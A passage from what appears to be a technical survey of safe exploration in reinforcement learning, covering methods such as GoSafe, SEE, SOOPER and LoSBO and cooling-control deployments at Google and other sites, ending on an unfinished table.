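GoSafe has three stages. It begins with ordinary SafeOpt from the machine's usual starting state. When that finds nothing new, GoSafe also varies the starting state to learn which states each safe setting can keep the machine safe from. Finally, it tries settings from anywhere in the search space. If the machine reaches the edge of the states it can recover from, GoSafe switches to a setting that is safe there. If the trial ends without a switch, GoSafe adds the new setting to the safe set and explores nearby settings with SafeOpt.

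In the stride example, the robot could try 8 cm directly. If it began to totter, it would go back to 4 cm, provided it had already learned that a 4 cm stride can recover from that posture. A trial at 6 cm would end in such a rescue, and one at 8 cm would let the robot explore the better region. A setting that led to a rescue is not necessarily bad, so GoSafe may try it again once it has learned to recover from more states.

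Baumann and colleagues proved that GoSafe is as safe as SafeOpt and finds the best safe setting under one further condition. While running that setting, the machine must never touch the edge of the largest set of states from which GoSafe can learn to recover. GoSafe cannot reach a gait that briefly passes through a posture with no known recovery, even if the gait is safe. It also requires smoothness in both the starting state and the setting, and a way to put the machine into chosen starting states. It must monitor the machine continuously, or often enough that a small safety margin covers the time between measurements.

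GoSafe was tested on a Furuta pendulum, which balances a pole at the end of a rotating arm. The learner tuned two controller parameters. After 20 trials with SafeOpt in the first region, GoSafe used 100 trials to learn about other starting states. It then searched for new regions and had to interrupt most of the trials in that search. It found a second safe region with a slightly better setting than any in the first, and the pole never dropped.

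A method that only discourages unsafe trials found a similar setting after 28 and 18 trials in two runs, but the pole failed 10 and 7 times. That method also assumed a smoother score, which let it search faster, so safety alone does not explain the difference in speed. On a sturdy pendulum, few engineers would run more than 100 extra trials to get a slightly better setting. On a robot like Leo, ten failures might ruin several gearboxes, but 100 extra trials would also wear the gears.

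Learning about starting states becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to machines with many state variables in *GoSafeOpt*, with similar guarantees, and tested it on a real robot arm.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) can reach separate safe regions straight away, without a backup, by relaxing the standard of safety. It treats a setting as safe if an optimistic estimate, $\mu + \beta\sigma$, is above the threshold, where $\mu$ is the model's estimate and $\sigma$ its uncertainty. But a setting that only just passes with $\beta = 0.5$ has a 31% chance of being safe under the model, and any positive $\beta$ puts that chance below one half. That risk may be acceptable where a failed trial does little harm and many settings are safe anyway.

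### When neither the safe zone nor the model can improve

SafeOpt and GoSafe choose one setting for a whole trial, whereas Yang and colleagues apply the cycle to individual actions, using an uncertain model of what each action might lead to. Their method, *Safe Equilibrium Exploration* (SEE), uses the current model to compute the largest safe zone, which is the set of all state-action pairs from which the machine can certainly avoid failure forever. It then collects data throughout that zone, removes from the model every outcome that the data contradict, and repeats both steps.

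Inside the safe zone, one trial of each state-action pair is enough, because the method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Outside it, the learner has to rely on continuity. Suppose a push at a tilt of 2° takes a robot to 3°, and the robot fails at 6°. For the same push at 1° more tilt, the initial model allows any result from 0° to 8°. If the response is Lipschitz with $L = 1.5$, the result must be within 1.5° of 3°, which narrows the range to 1.5° to 4.5°. If the robot has a safe action at each of those tilts, the push joins the safe zone. With $L = 4$, the model still allows results up to 7°, so the push stays forbidden.

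The zone and the model thus limit each other, because a small zone provides little data and a vague model permits only a small zone. Yang and colleagues proved that in SEE the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes vaguer. When a round changes neither, SEE has reached what they call the equilibrium of safe exploration. If the machine has finitely many states and actions, SEE reaches this equilibrium in a finite number of rounds.

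The zone cannot grow without the continuity assumption. It is already the largest zone the current model permits, so to enlarge it the learner has to rule out some possible outcome of an action outside it. All the data come from inside the zone, and without continuity the learner cannot use them to draw conclusions about actions outside it.

At equilibrium, the zone may still be smaller than the truly safe one, and it may leave out a separate safe region. The mathematical definition of the largest zone allows gaps between regions, but Yang and colleagues expect exploration in practice to grow outwards from the zone's edge, so a learner would have to start again on the other side of a gap.

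SEE was tested on three simulated tasks with coarse grids of states and actions. In one, the double integrator, the learner pushes an object back and forth along a line. In another, a unicycle moves at constant speed and has to steer round an obstacle. The learner violated no constraints.

| Task | Rounds to equilibrium | Share of the truly safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 8 | 100% |
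| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle | 10 | 96% |

The pendulum's shortfall could mean that data and continuity are not enough to clear the rest of the zone, or that the algorithm missed some deductions. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding every outcome that the data rule out, so SEE uses an approximation. Even the approximation becomes slow on large grids, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. The double integrator has only 6,355 such pairs.

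The results depended heavily on the Lipschitz constant the designer supplied. On the double integrator, where the true constant is 1.73, SEE still found the whole zone with an estimate of 1.90, but only about 1% of it with 2.00. On the pendulum, raising the constant from 3 to 4 cut the share found from 52% to 9%. The grid probably caused the sudden collapse. The vehicle's speed could rise by ever smaller amounts, so an overestimate only slowed it down. On a grid, the expansion stops if the learner cannot clear the nearest neighbour.

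For the pendulum and the double integrator, Yang and colleagues also gave SEE an exact model of a small area around the resting position. Without it, SEE found only 0.04% of the safe zone on the double integrator. The unicycle did not need this model because states beyond the obstacle were recognizably safe from the start. Yang and colleagues note that an initial model learned from recorded data can usually provide a starting zone too.

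### SOOPER: a cautious policy as a fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to loosen the limits. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a complete policy that is cautious but mediocre, such as one trained in a simulator. It lets the learner depart from this *prior policy* whenever the prior policy could still take over in time.

Safety here means keeping the expected total cost of an attempt within a budget $d$. A collision or a minute spent outside a permitted area adds to the cost, and later costs are discounted, as rewards are in the return. This is a weaker requirement than ruling out failure, unless the budget is zero.

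Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to an estimate of what is still to come:

$$\Phi = c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the machine takes the learner's action now and follows the prior policy afterwards. If $\Phi < d$, the machine takes the learner's action; otherwise it follows the prior policy.

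The pessimism comes from the learner's model of the machine. At every step of the predicted future, SOOPER adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty $\sigma_n$:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\right].$$

Suppose the budget is 10, the attempt has cost 4 so far, and the model predicts a further cost of 3. If the penalties for uncertainty add up to 4, then $\Phi = 11$, which is over budget, and the prior policy takes over. Once the learner has collected enough data to bring the penalties down to 1, $\Phi$ falls to 8 and the same action is allowed. The limit loosens as the model improves, and nobody has to adjust it by hand.

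The learner can take much greater risks when it plans, because it practises inside its own model, where accidents do no harm. It receives a bonus for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain, so it seeks out the data that will loosen the limit. An imagined attempt ends as soon as the switching rule would call in the prior policy, and the learner then receives a low estimate of what the prior policy would go on to earn. If that estimate is 20 points and the learner could safely earn 35 by continuing, it learns to avoid the switch. When Wendl and colleagues removed this early ending, the learner received no signal that it had triggered the prior policy, and costs stayed high on the two tasks they examined.

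### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues proved two results, both of which hold with a probability the designer chooses. SOOPER stays within the budget in every attempt, including the first. And its total shortfall over $N$ attempts, compared with the best policy that respects the budget, satisfies

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J^* - J(\bar\pi_n)\big) \le \mathcal{O}\!\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right),$$

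where $\bar\pi_n$ is the combination of learner and prior policy in attempt $n$. The factor $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the machine and itself grows with $N$. If it stayed constant, a hundred times as many attempts would increase the bound on the total only tenfold, and the average shortfall per attempt would fall to a tenth. In general the average falls towards zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of $N$, which holds only if the machine responds very smoothly.

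Wendl and colleagues measure each attempt's shortfall against the best policy within the budget, even if the learner could not reach that policy by small safe steps. They divide the shortfall into what the learner loses by planning imperfectly and what it loses when the prior policy takes over needlessly. The uncertainty during the attempt bounds both losses, and it shrinks as the learner collects data.

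Four assumptions support these results:

- Random disturbances are independent from step to step and follow a normal distribution with constant variance.
- The machine's response, the reward and the cost are Lipschitz, with known constants.
- The response belongs to a known class of smooth functions, with a known limit on its complexity.
- The prior policy is safe. It meets the budget from the start, and from every state its expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy.

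Under the last assumption, the prior policy could take over at no extra cost wherever the best policy would go, so unsafe gaps no longer matter. GoSafe has to learn where its backups work, whereas SOOPER's designer vouches for the prior policy in advance.

### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, then changed the physics before learning continued. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five. On each task, no other method that stayed within the budget performed clearly better than SOOPER. Two of the three competitors were standard methods with no safety guarantee during learning, and all three started from the same prior policies as SOOPER.

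The prior policy was useful for more than safety. In a navigation task, the researchers halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find. Learners that started from scratch did not master the task in 200 attempts, even with a prior policy or a brake to protect them. A learner that began as a copy of the prior policy, with only the brake as a backup, stayed safe but improved more slowly than SOOPER.

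On another navigation task, three prior policies that differed in caution all led to the same final performance. The prior policy therefore acted as a soft bias on this task, although it had been close to a hard restriction at the start. Designers still have to choose the penalty $\lambda$. On a pole swing-up task, a larger penalty kept costs within the budget more reliably, while a smaller one gave higher returns.

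The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller chose an action 60 times a second, with delays in the motors and the position measurements. Each collision added a cost that rose with the car's speed. Starting from a policy trained in a simple simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and stayed within the cost budget, on average over five repetitions.

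The theorems do not strictly cover these experiments. Several neural networks predict the car's motion, and their disagreement is used to measure uncertainty, but there is no proof that this measure is large enough. The assumption about disturbances seems less critical. SOOPER still met the budget in simulation when Wendl and colleagues added uniform random noise of up to a quarter of the maximum action.

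### Has the prior knowledge just moved elsewhere?

All these methods replace a fixed limit with assumptions, and the assumptions are prior knowledge too.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What may stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | A safe setting; smoothness of the score | Safe settings beyond an unsafe gap |
| GoSafe | The same, plus smoothness in the starting state and constant monitoring | Policies that pass through states with no known recovery |
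| SEE | A rough model with a safe starting zone; smoothness of the response | Actions that data and smoothness cannot clear |
| SOOPER | A policy that is safe in every state; smoothness; the type of disturbance | In theory, nothing within the budget |

Learning does contribute. In the vehicle example, the designer's two assumptions alone do not justify any speed above 8 m/s, and the measured stopping distances justify the higher speeds. The assumptions can also be rougher. To set a fixed cap of 15.6 m/s, a designer would need to know the braking power to within about 5%, whereas the smoothness constant was wrong by a factor of two. Such tolerance is not guaranteed, because in SEE's double integrator an overestimate of 16% was too much.

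But data collected within the safe limits cannot confirm the most important assumption, that the same constant holds beyond them. Suppose there is ice on the road 14 m from where the vehicle starts to brake. With its speed capped at 14.4 m/s, the vehicle stops within 13 m, on dry road, and every measurement fits the assumed constant. At 15.2 m/s, it reaches the ice before it can stop. The designer has to rule out such hazards some other way, such as by inspecting the road.

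Researchers have shifted this burden without removing it. Sui and colleagues point out that SafeOpt can do without the constant $L$ and rely on the intervals of its statistical model, but those intervals depend on how smooth the designer assumes the score to be. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) instead bases safety entirely on assumed limits on the slope and the noise, and uses the statistical model only to choose promising trials.

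*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates smoothness from data separately for small areas around the trials. The paper argues that even the correct constant for the whole search space is often too cautious, because behaviour tends to be least smooth in the unsafe areas that the learner avoids anyway. In the stride example, the score between 2 and 4 cm changes by at most 0.5 points per centimetre, a quarter of the overall bound. A local estimate can therefore speed up the expansion considerably, though the learner must still assume that the trials so far are representative of the area around them.

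SOOPER relies mostly on the prior policy for safety. For a walking robot, the fourth assumption would require a controller that recovers from every stumble at least as well as the best possible walker. A designer with such a controller has already solved most of the safety problem, and learning mainly improves performance. Wendl and colleagues also trained a prior policy for the real race car from 25,000 recorded time steps instead of a simulator, and SOOPER again improved on it within the budget. To record those steps safely, they had driven the car with the policy trained in the simulator.

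## What happens when the prior knowledge is wrong?

Prior knowledge can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. If it is too optimistic, it classifies something dangerous as safe and allows damage, as with the designer who overestimated a vehicle's brakes. An accident usually reveals this kind of error. Prior knowledge that is too pessimistic rules out something safe, and the error can last indefinitely because the learner never tries the safe option and so never collects the data that would correct it.

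The uncertain model of Yang and colleagues can have either error. The safety guarantee fails if the model leaves out an action's actual outcome, and the safe zone shrinks if the model allows for more outcomes than necessary.

### How wrong can a model be before learning does better?

Koryakovskiy compared model predictive control with reinforcement learning on a simulated cart that had to swing up a hanging pendulum, balance it and return to its starting point. Both controllers started with a frictionless model. The reinforcement learner practised on this model for 200,000 five-second attempts, about eleven and a half days of simulated time. The two controllers then behaved almost identically on the frictionless cart.

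Koryakovskiy then added friction to the pendulum's joint and measured each controller's *regret*, which is how much worse it performed than the best possible control of the cart with friction. Only some versions of the controllers could adapt to the change. The friction coefficients in the table are in N·s/m².

| Controller | How it adapts | Result as friction rises |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | It doesn't | Lowest regret at first; breaks the cart's position limits at 0.18 |
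| Learned policy | It doesn't | Lower regret than the fixed planner at 0.09; breaks the limits at 0.12 |
| Learned policy | 10,000 more attempts with friction | Lower regret than the fixed planner beyond 0.04 |
| Planner | Estimates the friction as it runs | Nearly constant regret, about a tenth of the retrained learner's |

The fixed planner and the retrained learner therefore break even at a friction level of about 0.04, which changes the energy the system uses by 6.1%. This percentage is a poor guide for other machines, since Koryakovskiy calls the energy measure ad hoc and tested only one simulated task. The break-even point must also depend on how much the learner practises. The extra 10,000 attempts took about 14 hours of simulated time, and with less practice the planner would probably have stayed ahead at higher levels of friction.

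The planner that estimates friction does so by finding the value that best fits its recent measurements. It can do this only because its model contains a term for friction. The designer has to know that the joint has friction and how friction acts, but not how strong it is. If the term is missing, friction becomes an error that the planner can't correct.

With little or no friction, the original model was about right, and the estimating planner did slightly worse than the fixed one. This is because it starts each run with a guess and corrects it during the first swing, when mistakes matter most.

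These planners also had an unrealistic advantage, since Koryakovskiy ignored their computation time. A planner fast enough for real use could plan only three seconds ahead instead of five. The retrained learner beat this faster planner up to a friction coefficient of about 0.07, even when the planner estimated the friction. Faster computation would narrow that gap.

Low regret did not guarantee safety. At a friction level of 0.09, the non-adaptive learned policy had lower regret than the fixed planner, yet it broke the position limits at a lower level of friction. Both kinds of adaptive controller stayed within the limits in the final tests, but the learned one could still break them during training.

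### Learning the model's errors

If a model lacks a term, a learner can estimate the missing part from data. Koryakovskiy did this with a *difference model*, a neural network $\mathcal{D}$ that corrects the prediction of an idealized simulator $f$:

$$x_{k+1} \approx f(x_k, u_k) + \mathcal{D}(x_k, u_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state and $u_k$ the action. The method has four steps:

1. Train a policy in the idealized simulator.
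2. Run it on the real machine with some exploration noise, and record 3,750 time steps.
3. Train the network on all the recorded differences between prediction and reality.
4. Train the policy further in the corrected simulator, then return to step 2.

Unlike MPML, this method doesn't need a planner that can handle footsteps, so Koryakovskiy could apply it to walking. The "real" machines were also simulations. The real pendulum was 64% heavier than the idealized one, and the real Leo had a torso a third heavier and friction in its joints. The table shows how much practice on the real machine each method needed, on average, to reach a target return.

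| Method | Pendulum | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | 68 min | 155 min |
| Starting with the policy from the idealized simulator | 19 min | 42 min |
| Difference model | 3 min | 8 min |

The real Leo walked 9.2 m in 20 seconds with the policy from the idealized simulator. It walked 14.9 m with the policy from the corrected simulator, as far as with a policy trained directly on it. The correction removed only 41% of the prediction error for Leo, compared with 99.8% for the pendulum, but that was enough because the simulator has to be accurate only in the states that a good gait passes through.

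Early in learning, after the first few corrections, the new policies sometimes failed on the real Leo. Koryakovskiy found that the hip angles in the corrected simulator differed greatly from those on the real robot after the first correction but roughly matched them after the ninth. Nothing limited how far a new policy could move away from the recorded data. Where there are no data, the correction is a guess, and a learner that maximizes its predicted return tends to favour overly optimistic guesses.

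The method corrects its optimism partly through failures, which supply some of the missing data. Koryakovskiy did not report how many falls this took or try the method on the physical Leo. A robot that breaks easily might not survive the first few rounds, even if practice takes eight minutes instead of 155. SOOPER addresses this weakness by penalizing uncertainty, which makes unfamiliar states look worse.

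### A risk cap that doesn't fit the prior

Too much caution can also do damage. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) had a simulated agent cross a narrow bridge on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent could step in four directions or stay put, and it moved as intended 96% of the time and otherwise slipped at random. Entering an unsafe cell ended the attempt. The agent could see which cells within two steps were unsafe, but had to learn how reliably its actions worked.

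For each action, the agent estimates the probability of every outcome and updates these estimates with experience. From them it calculates the expected risk $\bar\varrho$ of entering an unsafe cell within two steps, and adds a margin for uncertainty:

$$\Phi = \bar\varrho + \sqrt{\frac{V\,C}{1-C}}.$$

Here $V$ is the approximate variance of the risk estimate, and $C$ is the confidence the agent requires, which falls as the agent visits a cell more often. The agent may take only actions with $\Phi$ below a cap. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest expected risk.

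Mitta and colleagues tried three priors, which set the agent's initial estimates. The uninformative prior makes all five outcomes of an action equally likely. The weak prior gives the intended outcome a probability of 75%, and the accurate prior gives it its true probability, 96%. The results are averages over ten agents. In the remaining attempts, the agent ran out of time.

| Prior | Risk cap | Attempts that crossed the bridge | Attempts that ended in an unsafe cell |
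|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 81% | 11% |
| Uninformative | 1% | 34% | 28% |
| Weak | 33% | 85% | 6% |
| Weak | 1% | 77% | 0.1% |
| Accurate | 1% | 81% | 3% |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 84% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary learning, no cap | – | 28% | 66% |

With the uninformative prior and a 1% cap, the agent crossed fewer than 30 times in its first 500 attempts. Mitta and colleagues extended the experiment to 1,500 attempts, but more than half of the agents still did not learn a near-optimal route. With a 33% cap, the same prior led to near-optimal behaviour within about 200 attempts.

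When the uninformed agent is two cells from a straight unsafe edge, it assumes that any action has a 1/5 chance of moving it one cell closer, and that from there it has a 1/5 chance of going over the edge. Every action therefore has an expected risk of 4%, so a 1% cap rules them all out. The agent falls back on the least risky action, but all the actions are tied, so it picks one at random. If that action happens not to bring it closer to the edge, the action's estimated risk falls, and the agent repeats it on every later visit. In one run, an agent chose to stay where it was and kept doing so until it slipped.

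Even right beside the edge, the uninformative prior gives an expected risk of $0.2 + 3 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 32\%$, just under the 33% cap. Once the margin for uncertainty has shrunk, the agent can therefore try different actions there and learn which ones work.

The strict cap also led to more than twice as many failures per attempt. The cap protects the agent only while at least one available action satisfies it. An agent stuck near danger without such an action can still fail, and the longer it stays there, the more likely it is to fail.

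Better knowledge did not always make the agent safer either. Under the 1% cap, the accurate prior led to about 30 times as many failures as the weak one. The accurate prior included the correct 1% chance of slipping in any particular wrong direction, so the agent accepted routes right beside unsafe cells. The weak prior used 6.25%, which kept the agent a cell further away. The cap covers only two steps at a time, while a crossing takes at least 22, so small risks add up. When Mitta and colleagues lowered the cap to 0.33%, the agent with the accurate prior rarely failed and crossed more often.

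The weak prior's pessimism thus made up for a cap that was too lenient, but this depended on the task. When the agent could also move diagonally, the weak prior led it to cross in only 3.5% of attempts under the 1% cap, compared with 89% under the 33% cap. Mitta and colleagues suggest that the lower cap was too strict. With diagonal moves, a cell beside a straight edge has three unsafe neighbours instead of one. Two cells from the edge, the expected risk of moving parallel to it rises from 0.4% to about 2.3%, which is above the 1% cap.

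### Guarantees that rest on unmeasurable constants

A designer can at least judge whether a prior such as "moves work 75% of the time" is plausible. Some safety guarantees depend on constants that are much harder to judge. SafeOpt's intervals, for example, extend $\beta$ times the model's uncertainty $\sigma$ to either side of each estimate. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined how to choose $\beta$. One valid choice is

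$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\Big(I + \frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\Big)\right)}.$$

The designer chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the intervals are wrong. $R$ describes the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the statistical model assumes, and the matrix $K_t$ contains the similarities between the settings tried so far. The difficult constant is $B$, an upper limit on the *norm* of the unknown score function. The norm roughly measures how strongly the function varies, with rapid variations counting most.

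Mathematicians have many formulas for this norm, but Fiedler and colleagues found no way to get a numerical limit on it from realistic engineering knowledge. Every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as a fixed $\beta$ of 2, 3 or 4, and so lost the guarantee.

One experiment measured the consequences by running each method 10,000 times on each of 100 randomly generated functions with a norm of 10. A run counts as unsafe if it tries any setting whose value is below the safety threshold. Final performance is how far the chosen setting's value exceeds that threshold, as a share of the largest possible margin.

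| Basis for safety | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\beta = 2$ | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| $B = 2.5$, too low | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| $B = 10$, correct | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| $B = 20$, too high | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 77% |
| Limits on slope and noise (LoSBO) | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 91% |

When $B$ was too low, 13.4% of runs on the worst function were unsafe, although the designer had asked for at most 1%. Doubling the correct value stopped two thirds of the runs before they started, so a designer can't just choose a large $B$ to be safe. Nor can the designer tune $B$ on the machine, because the tuning trials would also have to be safe.

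The last row shows what Fiedler and colleagues proposed instead, *Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization* (LoSBO). It assumes that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and that no measurement is off by more than $E$. If a trial at $x$ gives a score of $y$, another setting $x'$ is safe whenever

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $h$ is the safety threshold. The true score at $x$ is at least $y - E$, and it can fall by at most $L\,d(x,x')$ on the way to $x'$. In the stride-length example, where $h = 2$ and $L = 2$ per centimetre, suppose a 4 cm stride scores 5.1 with an error of at most 0.3. All strides within $(5.1 - 0.3 - 2)/2 = 1.4$ cm of it are then safe.

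LoSBO still uses the statistical model to choose promising trials, but a poor model can now only slow the search. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, the safety guarantee holds with certainty, not just with some probability. In exchange, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best reachable setting.

The experiment gives LoSBO an advantage because Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from each test function and added 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown machine. The table therefore shows the effect of a wrong $B$ but not of a wrong $L$. In a shorter paper for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leave it to the engineer to judge each case.

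*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* argues that $L$ is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Like *PACSBO* (2024), it instead estimates the norm from data as the trials proceed. The objection about estimation is fair, but engineers can discuss a limit on slope in physical terms, such as how much a gait can worsen when the stride grows by a centimetre, which makes a bad value easier to notice before the first trial.

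### Training for a range of models

A designer who doesn't know the right value can train for many values at once. *Domain randomization* changes the simulator's masses, friction, delays and other parameters $\xi$ between attempts, and the learner looks for the policy with the best average return:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\big].$$

The designer chooses the distribution $p$. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) tested how wide it should be by racing small drones through seven gates on a figure-of-eight course. They measured each drone's parameters, then multiplied them by random factors during training. At 10% randomization, the factors lay between 0.9 and 1.1. They also trained a general policy on ranges wide enough to cover two quite different drones. The table averages three 12-second flights of the smaller drone and simulations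 of the same flights.

| Randomization | Return in simulation | Return in real flight | Gates passed in real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 8 | 6 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 39 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 35 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 37 |
| General policy | 70 | 49 | 31 |

The policy trained without randomization performed best in simulation but was nearly useless on the real drone. Training with a randomization range of 10% produced a policy that worked on the real drone. Wider ranges reduced the gap between simulated and real performance, but mostly by making the drone slower in simulation. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) also finds that more randomization makes a racing policy more robust but limits its performance.

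A range helps only if it comes close to the real machine. In simulation, policies trained for one drone crashed in almost every attempt to fly the other, even with a 30% range, because the two drones' ranges did not overlap. The general policy flew both real drones.

Randomization slows the drone because it rewards the policy that does best on average over all the simulated drones, which may not be the best one for the real drone. More training over the same range therefore can't recover the lost speed, even though randomization, unlike a speed cap, removes no policies. Ferede and colleagues also tried giving the policy the drone's true parameters as inputs and, to their surprise, saw no clear improvement.

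Randomization does not always make a policy slower. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports similar results in simulation with and without it, and slightly higher average speeds with it. Randomizing the strength of the motors' response brought no clear benefit on the real robot.

A wide range also can't make up for physics that the simulator lacks. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding extra torques at the robot's joints. The simulator's equations determine what form these torques can take. If the simulator's motor model leaves out how friction changes as a joint starts to move, no choice of parameters will reproduce that change. The cart's planner had the same problem when its model had no term for friction.

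Cha and colleagues instead generate the extra torques with a small neural network, which has a limited output and gets new random weights in every attempt. This trains the policy on many kinds of error that the simulator's own parameters can't produce. On a 180 cm, 100 kg humanoid robot, it worked better than ordinary randomization, both in simulation and in reality. The designer still has to choose the limit on these torques, much as ordinary randomization needs a range that balances robustness against performance.

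*Physical AI* (2026) warns that overly broad ranges produce cautious policies without fixing the failures that occur in use. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises designers to measure the machine as accurately as practical and randomize only what remains uncertain. Designers can also fit the distribution to recordings from the real machine before training, an approach that *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses mathematically. Like the data behind a difference model, these recordings cover only situations in which someone has already run the machine.

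## How have builders of working systems set the balance?

Designers of working systems have to choose limits, priors and simulator settings before they can know how wrong those choices are. Operators of cooling plants have usually started with tight limits and loosened them later. Builders of racing drones train them in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, while teams that train robots on hardware keep a recovery controller or a person ready to take over. Most of these teams explain their choices clearly, but few have measured how much those choices reduced performance.

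### Google's narrow limits on cooling

A data centre's cooling controller sets the fans, pumps and chillers, and the main danger is that the servers overheat. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that only recommended settings, which operators checked and applied by hand. Its successor, described by Gamble and Gao (2018) in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety constraints.

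Google relied on eight safety mechanisms. One discarded any action in which the system had low confidence. Another checked each chosen action against the operators' list of constraints, then again at the plant against the local control system's own list. If the system broke a constraint anyway, the plant switched to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the old hand-written rules at any time.

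Gamble and Gao also restricted the system to a narrower operating range. They acknowledged that this gave up some energy savings, but said that safety and reliability came first and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. They did not estimate how much savings were lost.

Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Since they had not yet widened the range, the gain presumably came from a smaller learning error rather than from less excess caution. Someone who saw only the early 12% could easily have blamed the limits for a shortfall that more data would remove.

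### When the old controller has more freedom than the learner

Cooling an ordinary building is harder in some ways than cooling a data centre, because demand changes with the number of people inside and the plant has several chillers to coordinate. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the core of Google's data-centre algorithm for two such sites, a university campus and a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

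The building managers and Trane, which supplied the control systems, helped draw up 59 constraints on actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as water temperatures. The learner could never break a constraint on actions, but it could occasionally break one on measurements because nobody could guarantee future temperatures.

At each step, the system generated up to 100,000 actions that met the first kind of constraint. For each one, a group of neural networks predicted the measurements, and the action stayed in the running only if

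$$\mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c \le u,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average prediction, $\sigma_c$ is the disagreement between the networks, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose the water must not exceed 8 °C, the average prediction is 7 °C and $\alpha$ is 1. The action passes if $\sigma_c$ is 0.5 °C but not if it is 1.5 °C. As in SOOPER, the limit therefore loosens as the model improves.

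The hand-written constraints caused more trouble. At some steps they conflicted and left the learner no permitted action. Luo and colleagues also regularly compared the learner's decisions with those of the old rule-based controller. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that the learner would also have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. These constraints were stricter than the managers required in practice, so the team relaxed them. An existing controller can thus provide an easy way to check for overly strict constraints, though it can reveal only the safe actions that it happens to take.

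The managers could readily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to write down every rule behind those judgements, so more diligence would not easily have prevented the problem. Some of the limits were so tight that the old controller broke them too.

The team compared the learner with the old controller for three months at each site, mostly by alternating them daily. The learner used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it met the constraints on measurements about as often as the old controller. The comparison was fairly demanding because the team had tuned the old controller beforehand.

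Savings grew during the trial, but more data, software fixes and cooler weather could all have contributed. The trials were too short to test each design choice separately, so the benefit of relaxing the constraints remains unknown.

The learner still faced one large restriction, a hand-written rule that decided how many chillers to run. The rule was kept because the chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the learner looked only 15 minutes ahead. The number of chillers running affects energy use a good deal. At one site, two chillers used more energy than one when the cooling load was 200 tons, but less than one when it was 800 tons. Nobody measured how much energy a learner could have saved by making this decision itself.

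The old controller's records were about ten times as plentiful as the learner's own, but the old controller nearly always used the same settings. Networks trained on these records therefore predicted energy use from the weather and the load alone, so they were useless for choosing between actions. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data from the learner's own control.

### A restriction whose cost shows

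Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to measuring how much a restriction reduces performance. Their learner controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The operator let it control only four units in each room at first, then six once the results were good, and finally all ten or eleven.

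The table shows the reduction in cooling energy per unit of server energy, compared with the conventional controllers that otherwise ran the rooms.

| Units under the learner's control | Period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
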